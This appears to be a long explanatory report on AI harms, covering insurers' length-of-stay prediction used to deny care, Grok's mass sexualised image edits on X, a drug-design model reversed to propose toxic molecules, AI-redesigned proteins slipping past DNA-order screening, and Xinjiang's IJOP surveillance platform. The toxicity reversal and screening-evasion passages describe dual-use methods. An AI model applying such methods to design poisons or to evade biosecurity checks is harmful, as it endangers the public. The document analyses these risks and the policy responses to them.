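Under traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, and 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. Insurers negotiate their own prices, but the difference is probably similar. At Medicare's prices, an insurer that wrongly refuses the stay and pays for the visits instead saves $12,743. If one in ten such patients appeals and all of them win, the insurer still saves an average of about $11,500 per wrong denial. If it wrongly approves the stay, it spends an extra $12,743.

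Appeals are supposed to make insurers bear the cost of their mistakes, but at these rates insurers bear only a tenth of it, so *s* in the adoption formula is low.

A patient who goes home too early may end up back in hospital at the insurer's expense. Lost appeals can also damage an insurer's public star rating. In a training presentation, Humana warned staff that its rating suffers when the outside body that hears second-level appeals overturns the company's decisions.

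Internal documents from CVS show the incentive. In 2019 the company tested a model that would automatically approve some hospital and nursing admissions and leave the rest to staff. Set to approve as many requests as possible, it approved 2.1% that staff thought the company should have denied, and CVS calculated a net loss of more than $400,000. A stricter setting reduced these "mistakes" to 1.5% and produced a net saving of about $3.6 million. The calculation did not include harm to patients who wrongly missed out on care. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

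In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify the cases that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process". The Senate subcommittee suspected that the company was more interested in denials that patients might contest than in wrongful denials generally. If so, the patients least likely to appeal would benefit least.

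The insurers' best defence is that a shorter stay does not necessarily mean worse care. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients do as well as others, or better, despite getting less post-acute care. One found that Medicare Advantage patients with hip fractures were less likely to return to hospital. Most of this research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before the increases in the table.

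UnitedHealth also points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. But when an insurer denies a stay, the government's fixed payment for that member does not change. Competition may lead insurers to pass on some of the saving as lower premiums or extra benefits such as dental care. The subcommittee cites an estimate that the government spent 22% more on Medicare Advantage members in 2024 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

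### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly and seldom requires approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial of advance approval, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Emergency care is exempt. A provider that does not ask for approval faces a review before Medicare pays.

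Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that the company's reviews prevent, adjusted for quality. If the share were 10%, blocking a $20,000 implant would earn the company $2,000 whether or not the patient needed it. This incentive is worse than an insurer's in one respect, because the company does not pay the hospital bill if the patient deteriorates.

The safeguards are stronger than those in many private plans. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, providers can resubmit as often as they like, and patients keep their normal right to appeal. Medicare can audit the companies and penalise poor performance. It also planned to exempt providers whose requests nearly always meet the rules.

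There is a good case for checking these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than any plausible increase in wounds. In a 2002 trial, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis worked no better than a sham operation. Correctly refusing such an operation saves public money and spares the patient the risks of surgery.

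Savings alone can't show whether the trial is working, because wrongful refusals save money too. Savings on skin substitutes would be especially misleading, since Medicare sharply cut the price it pays for them the same month the trial began. Having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, would be more informative.

### Limits on automated denials

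Several states now restrict the use of software to deny care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers' AI from relying solely on data about groups of patients. Texas has banned automated systems from making such denials, "wholly or partly", since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each such denial since July 2026. These laws give little protection to the patients for whom UnitedHealth uses nH Predict, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

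Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to cover post-acute care on the same terms as traditional Medicare. If a patient meets the criteria for a nursing facility, the insurer can't insist on cheaper home visits instead. Medicare officials said in February 2024 that insurers may use AI to help predict a length of stay, but must base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

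The Senate subcommittee objected that the guidance did not explain how to stop a prediction from influencing the person making the decision. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools, write rules to prevent undue influence on reviewers, and report denials by type of care.

Since the start of 2026, insurers have had to give a specific reason whenever they refuse advance approval. They must also publish yearly figures on approvals, denials and appeals, but only as totals across all services. Such totals can hide a sharp rise in denials for one service. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold, while its overall denial rate went from 7.3% to 7.6%.

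## Image generators used to undress women and girls

Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation. Programs that make them from ordinary photographs, often called "nudify" apps, have existed since 2019. A woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude usually has no connection with the company whose software made it, unlike a patient whose insurer stops paying for her care, who at least has a contract with the insurer. The largest known wave of sexualised images came in the winter of 2025–26, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children.

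### How software fills in part of a photograph

Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to millions of pictures and teaching a neural network to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The trained model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has a picture that fits a written description. To edit a photograph, it keeps part of the original and generates the rest to match the surrounding light, colours and edges.

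Image generators can fill in part of a photo with invented detail. When someone removes a passer-by from a holiday photo, the software has no record of what was behind them, so it generates plausible sand and sea. It can replace a woman's clothes with a naked body in the same way. The result joins her face to a body based on pictures of other people, so it reveals nothing about her real body, but it can still humiliate her.

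Developers can make nudes harder to produce by leaving nude pictures out of the training data. That does less to prevent images of people in underwear or swimwear, which made up much of the wave made with Grok. Some legitimate tools need to draw swimwear on people, such as editors that let shoppers see themselves in a swimsuit.

### From a desktop program to a reply on X

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer began selling a desktop program that did nothing except turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The programmer withdrew it within days of the first news coverage, but copies spread. In 2020 the security firm Sensity found that users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Websites and phone apps followed, and their customers needed neither skill nor a powerful computer. Shultz, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, says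 a headshot or campaign portrait is enough to produce a fake within seconds.

Grok is a general-purpose assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to an Independent story carried by Newswav. A user could reply to anybody's picture with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered version publicly. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days that followed, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

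Users needed only Grok's image editor to cause this harm, not its ability to answer questions or write code. X later restricted the editor while the chatbot kept running. Nudify sites had offered the same capability for years, but X provided it for free on a network where hundreds of millions of people already posted their photographs. The episode therefore supports the claim that capability is a poor guide to harm, because what changed was how many people the tool could reach.

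### How many images, and how many of children

Conger and colleagues took 525,000 of the images from the first week of January. They used one AI model to find those that contained women and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised. That share would mean about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million from that period, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

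Both counts include images that are not nudes. CCDH counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and neither group could tell who had consented. The 3 million would therefore include a picture that a man requested of himself in a bikini as a joke.

CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, suggests a lower figure. Among 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day, a manual check of apparent minors found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate the total would be about 7,000, though the collection ended before the peak.

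*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, because the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. But all of these estimates are in the thousands.

### What X changed

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia had blocked Grok, and French officials had widened an investigation of X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

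On 14 January X said it would stop letting anyone use the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that the restriction applied only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could make sexual images in private.

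Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. The company says its current image tool has "rigorous protections".

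Vergnolle gives some reasons why the first safeguards were so weak. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

### Who asks, who appears and who earns

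Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the person asking had not written the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions, so it doesn't directly measure how often people altered someone else's photo. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Women made up 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing. Most requesters showed no face in their profile picture, but 83% of those who did appeared to be male. Some teenage girls posted photos of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and men replied with sexual requests, which Grok carried out.

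Women and girls make up an even larger share of the victims of dedicated apps, 99% according to the Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women.

Many of the people who make these pictures are schoolchildren. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, boys made and shared fake nudes of more than 20 local schoolgirls, and a youth court later gave 15 children a year's probation. The research group AlgorithmWatch cites a report in Der Spiegel that fake nudes of young women and girls circulated at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities in 2024. Some people used them for blackmail. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child protection group Thorn, found that about one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and one in 17 had been targeted themselves.

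A fake picture can harm a victim even when her friends know it is fake. *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021), by Clare McGlynn and colleagues, draws on interviews with 75 people whose intimate images were taken, faked or shared without their consent. Many said the abuse had divided their lives into before and after, and that they constantly feared the pictures would turn up again. Most of these cases involved real photographs, so the study is only indirect evidence about fakes. Tech Policy Press reports that "Laura", a sex worker who was used to posting nude pictures of herself, felt sick when she found a fake that only showed her kissing a celebrity. She was upset because she had lost control of her own image.

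The sellers earn modest sums from a large number of people. Indicator, a publication about online deception, studied 85 nudify sites in 2025 and estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. That is at most about 16 cents per visitor each month, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how many visitors pay. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, so larger companies earn something too.

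X could gain from the attention. In early January its head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that engagement was the highest in the company's history. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

Market pressure does little to protect the victims, because the paying customers get what they want. A woman can close her account on X, but that won't stop other people from posting altered photographs of her. In the adoption formula, *s* (the share of other people's losses that the deployer bears) therefore depends almost entirely on the law.

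### Misuse and harm by design

A nudify app is a case of harm by design, because its seller advertises it for undressing people. If someone gets the same result from a general photo editor whose developer tried to prevent this, that is misuse.

Grok falls somewhere between the two. X's rules forbade non-consensual nudity, and xAI has sued users it accuses of evading its blocks. But xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode, Musk had joined in the bikini trend, and Vergnolle argues that the missing safeguards "were removed, or never built". Calling the whole episode misuse would put too much of the blame on users, since xAI could easily have foreseen what they would do.

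Photo editors need different remedies from nudify apps because they have many harmless uses, while nudify apps have almost none. For example, if an editor receives 10 million requests a day and 100,000 of them are attempts to undress someone, a filter that stops 99% of those attempts still lets 1,000 through. If the filter also wrongly refuses 1% of the other 9.9 million requests, it blocks 99,000 harmless edits a day, such as retouching photos for a swimwear catalogue or a breast cancer leaflet.

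A filter that blocks undressing would stop nearly every sale of a nudify app, so the seller has no reason to add one. The public would lose almost nothing if the app closed. Regulators can therefore reasonably require safeguards and monitoring from the makers of general image generators while trying to shut down dedicated nudify apps.

### Cutting off the apps

When the Dutch online safety organisation Offlimits (2025) examined ten nudify websites, it found no apps made specifically to undress people in Apple's or Google's stores. In January 2026, however, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found 102 apps in the two stores that could do so. Those apps had earned $117 million in total, an unknown share of it from undressing. The two findings can both be true because an app that undresses people can present itself as a general image editor or face-swapper, so a store that checks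 only developers' descriptions will miss it.

Offlimits also found that a simple web search led to directories of nudify sites. According to The Fuller Project, Google promised in 2024 to remove such links or rank them lower, but the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that it was lagging behind. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that posts on X promote undressing tools, and that the problem persists on Meta's platforms although Meta has blocked search terms and gone to court.

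Companies can shut down these sites by withdrawing services the sites depend on. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak, closed in 2025 after a company it depended on stopped serving it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024, and within a year ten were offline or blocked in California. But new sites are cheap to set up, and some now take cryptocurrency, which makes a ban by card companies less effective.

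The models behind the apps are also hard to remove. When a regulator closes an app, someone else can build another on the same model. AI Forensics audited image tools on a large platform where developers share open models and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. It warned a dozen websites in May, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*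 (2026) explains how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline.

The act gave many victims a legal right to fast removal that they didn't have before, but each victim has to find the picture first, and by then other people may have saved it. At the pace of early January, Grok would have produced almost 550,000 sexualised images in 48 hours. The removal duty also doesn't help a girl whose classmates pass a picture around on their phones, although the criminal ban may.

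Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, opposed the Take It Down Act's removal rules. A platform can be penalised for leaving up an unlawful image but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so deleting the post is the safest response to almost any request. US copyright law lets people contest the removal of their posts and penalises knowingly false requests, but the Act does neither. Someone could use it against a news photograph, a satirical picture or consensual pornography. President Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported the criminal penalties but also warned that the removal process was open to misuse.

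These objections are strong, but they are mostly reasons to change the procedure. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, penalise deliberately false requests and let people appeal after removal. Platforms can reverse a wrongful removal, but not the spread of an intimate image that thousands of people have copied. Platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders can't tell how common wrongful removals are.

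### Laws against the tools

Minnesota went further than Congress and banned the capability, in a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Penalties are up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that all but one of the state's legislators supported the bill.

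xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech, and the US Justice Department backed the company. In September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage and had not shown irreparable harm. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes the judge's description of the harm from the technology as "undisputed". On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons.

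Some critics of nudify apps also oppose the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, says people should shun the apps and their users but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad", meaning that it forbids far more speech than it needs to. The ban also imposes strict liability, so a company is responsible even if it was careful. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what an AI company has to know or intend before a court can hold it liable. In the example of the photo editor, the 1,000 images a day that get past a filter could cost its developer $500 million a day. Few companies would offer photo editing in Minnesota on those terms, though the same penalty would be appropriate for a dedicated nudify app.

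British law now targets the people who make the images as well as the platforms. Since early 2026 it has been an offence to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The government has also promised to ban nudification tools. Existing rules fit these tools poorly. In November 2025, for example, the regulator Ofcom fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages rather than for generating nude images of people.

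Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, says the regulator has set aside several questions about child users for now to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had made no finding against X after nine months.

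The European Union has the broadest prohibition now in force. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Unlike Minnesota's law, the ban allows general tools with adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). It therefore distinguishes general tools that people misuse from tools designed to cause harm.

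Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban, since its Digital Services Act already required X to deal with these risks. The European Commission's investigation of X under that law was still open in early December. Vergnolle has a point about X, but small nudify sites don't have to produce the risk reports required of very large platforms.

On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the only site that appeared to have closed was under Estonian jurisdiction, where European authorities can reach the operator directly. Curbing operators elsewhere will depend largely on the companies that bring them customers.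 The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading.

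## A drug-discovery model turned to designing poisons

Software that designs medicines can also design poisons. In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, showed this with their own program. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them and nobody was hurt, so the exercise is evidence only of potential harm from narrow AI.

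### From avoiding toxicity to seeking it

The company's molecule generator proposed new molecules, and other models predicted how each would behave in the body. Because a good drug acts on a disease without poisoning the patient, the generator normally favoured molecules with useful predicted effects and penalised predicted toxicity.

The organisers of a Swiss conference on security threats from new chemistry and biology invited the company to talk about how people might misuse such tools. Its staff had spent years trying to keep toxicity out of drugs and had barely considered misuse. For the talk, they made the generator reward predicted toxicity. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the results included known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

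The researchers did not publish the structures. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with the security researcher Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), notes that nobody reported any harm but describes the risk of future harm as credible.

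### The same predictions serve both purposes

A route planner for cyclists could use the crash rate on every street to find the safest route. If it estimated that three routes across town have 1, 4 and 20 crashes per million trips, it would recommend the first. Someone who wanted cyclists to get hurt could use the same estimates to recommend the third. The developer couldn't prevent this by deleting the crash data, because the planner needs that data to keep cyclists off dangerous streets.

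Drug designers have the same problem. A program that avoids poisons must estimate what is poisonous, and a more accurate estimate helps a poisoner as well as a chemist. Technology that can serve both good and harmful ends is usually called "dual use", a term that NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* also applies to synthetic DNA.

Whoever can set such a program's objective decides what it looks for. Optum chose the target of its hospital risk score, and hospitals bought the score unchanged. Urbina's team could reverse the generator's objective because they had the whole program. A customer who could only send requests to the company's server, with the toxicity penalty fixed, could not have reversed it. The researchers therefore said they would restrict outside access to their models, though one company's restrictions achieve less if people can download similar software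 for free.

### What 40,000 predictions prove

The figure of 40,000 is a poor guide to how many real poisons the program found. Suppose a generator considers 4 million molecules, of which 400 are extremely toxic. If it flags all 400 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will list about 40,400 molecules. About 99% of those will be mistakes, but the list will still include 400 real poisons.

Nobody knows what proportion of the predictions were right, because finding out would mean making the molecules. The known weapons on the list suggest that some were, especially since the model's training data did not include them. But that doesn't show that the unfamiliar molecules would work. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responds "Well, maybe" to the researchers' statement that they had turned a medical tool into a generator of likely deadly molecules.

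To turn even a correct prediction into a weapon, someone would still have to work out how to make the molecule, obtain the materials, produce enough of it and deliver it to victims. The exercise covered none of these steps.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that reversing such a model is easy but says that nearly everyone in the field already knew this. He puts the likelihood of an AI-designed chemical weapon becoming more than a theoretical threat at "very, very low". Models can't reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to make, and many promising drug candidates fail for reasons that no model predicted. A weapon also needs physical properties that a toxicity score does not measure. Above all, governments willing to break the ban on chemical weapons have little need for new ones, because the old ones are deadly enough. He worries that alarming headlines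 will lead to rules that obstruct medical research without stopping a determined attacker.

Von Csefalvay's argument is strongest for governments, which have their own laboratories and experts. Someone without those resources would gain little from a list of molecules, so the exercise probably added little risk. But he was judging the models of 2022, and other kinds of AI may now help with the steps the exercise left out.

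Experts disagree about how much of an obstacle those steps are. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually acquired only in a laboratory. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. The paper is about general-purpose models, but these can now operate specialised scientific tools for a user, so the danger from a narrow tool depends partly on what people can combine it with.

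### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Biologists often order the DNA they need from companies, and many of these companies check orders for genes that come from dangerous pathogens or encode toxins. This makes DNA synthesis a convenient place to stop an attacker, whatever software they used to design the sequence.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening programs could still detect dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The study, led by Microsoft scientists and published in *Science*, used freely available design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The programs could not reliably detect the variants, because most programs checked for similarity to known threats and some of the variants looked quite different.

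The researchers fixed the gap before announcing it, much as security experts do with software flaws. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, says that they worked with four commercial DNA suppliers. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that they had a patch after ten months and distributed it to suppliers around the world. Donlon reports that the patched programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. That figure applies to the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work, not to all 75,000.

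Like the poison exercise, the study took place entirely on computers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, the computer scientist Natalio Krasnogor takes the risk seriously but says that getting from a sequence to a useful amount of working toxin is "far from simple". Many of the designs may be impossible to make in quantity. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important check on the results, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. He welcomed the repair and asked what other weaknesses had yet to be found.

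James Diggans, a co-author of the study, works for the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. In ten years the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement, and he thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". That record is useful evidence of how rarely people try, but it can't include any order that got past the screening, and the study showed that some could have.

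### Who can get the tools

An international panel of AI experts reviewed specialised biological tools in 2026. It cited research that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools was both fully open source and rated as having high potential for misuse. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

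The panel did not conclude that these tools had made an attack likely. It noted that designs often fail in the laboratory and that researchers rarely measure how AI affects the whole process of making a weapon, partly because such studies could be dangerous or illegal. It also reported that a model had designed a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria rather than people, which shows that designs can work outside a computer. However, the panel counts some adaptable biological models of this kind as general-purpose AI.

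Developers can limit misuse by leaving data on dangerous pathogens out of a model's training, or by giving only selected researchers access to the model, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaProteo, its protein designer. But users can often remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't recall the copies. Restrictions can also hinder medical research, because researchers use many of the same tools to design treatments. Losing free software would probably hurt poorly funded university laboratories most.

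Wittmann and colleagues restricted access to their data instead. A separate nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate reason to see the sensitive parts. This lets other researchers check the work without making those parts public, though they have to trust the nonprofit's judgement.

Google DeepMind has also shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. A DNA supplier could use the mark to tell where a design came from. But a missing mark would prove nothing, since other developers' tools may not add one.

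osint4cbrne's *Mind the Chemical Gap* says that tests of the most advanced AI models measure biological risk in detail but mostly neglect chemical weapons. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban, published a report by its AI working group. The report was mainly optimistic and presented AI as a way to check countries' declarations and corroborate reports of attacks. But the same ability to recognise dangerous molecules that makes a model useful to weapons inspectors could also help a poisoner.

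### American rules on DNA orders

Until recently, US suppliers screened orders voluntarily. A supplier that screens pays for software and staff and may lose customers to a cheaper competitor that doesn't, while the benefit goes to the people an attack might have killed. In the adoption formula, skipping the checks saves the supplier money, and *s*, the share of other people's losses that the supplier bears, is close to zero unless the law raises it.

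On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in laboratories, which must normally block any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

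The reporting duty is an important addition because a customer whose suspicious order is refused can try another supplier. A report gives the police a chance to find out who placed the order.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. It also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University raises this concern but calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will now screen all their customers, which would make misuse harder for a skilled person acting alone.

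Congress is considering bills that would go further. One, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers' support makes commercial sense because a universal requirement would stop competitors from undercutting those that already screen, while the AI companies would get a safeguard that others have to operate.

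The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

A US policy from July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research calls for monitoring the dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The head of the National Institutes of Health said the policy treats some experiments as too risky to pursue.

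### A small chance of an enormous loss

Finding medicines sooner benefits drug companies and the patients who get them. Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, expects AI-designed proteins to help treat cancer and immune diseases, and points to work on new antidotes for snake venom. The gains are uneven so far. *Bridging the AI Divide in Drug Discovery* (Hlozek, Duran-Frigola and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI is already integral to drug discovery in rich countries, but researchers in much of Africa have not yet widely adopted it. A contagious weapon could kill people in any country, including people the new medicines never reach.

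Estimating the harm from an attack that has not happened requires guessing both its probability and its size, whereas the Dutch benefits agency could count the families who lost money, even if it did so late and badly. If better design tools raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, they would add an average of 10 deaths a year, which faster drug discovery could easily outweigh. If they raised it by 1 in 1,000, they would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and the case for restrictions would be much stronger.

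Past experience can't show which figure is closer. Even if the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 97.5% chance of going 25 years without one. The lack of such attacks, which reassures Diggans, is good evidence that they aren't frequent but weak evidence against a very small yearly risk.

Compensation does little for a loss this large. If a software company worth $50 million negligently contributed to an attack that did $50 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of a cent for every dollar lost. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore not make the company as careful as the possible damage warrants, even if a court could trace the weapon to its software.

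Protective measures therefore have to work before an attack or limit the damage during one. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that DNA screening is necessary but only one of many tools, according to 王. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

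## Surveillance software in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police computer system in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west. From late 2016 it gave officials names of people to investigate, and officials sent many of them to political indoctrination camps without trial. The detainees were mainly Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who make up about 45% of the region's 26 million inhabitants, and members of smaller Muslim groups. The Chinese government says the system protects the public from terrorism.

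Unlike the poison-design exercise, the IJOP was part of officials' daily work, and the people it harmed were the people they were looking for.

### One file per person

Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform using police procurement notices that went back to August 2016. It then obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officials to the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered the code. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes the information the app requested and the instructions it gave officials.

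The platform linked the data it held on each person to their national identity number. Officials entered details such as height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation during home visits and street checks. Checkpoints, cameras and devices that detect nearby phones recorded people's movements. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases. Drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol since 2016.

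Each of these records reveals little by itself. A petrol station's records show who bought fuel, and the vehicle register shows who owns a car. Together they show that a woman has filled up her father's car, which the platform flagged for investigation.

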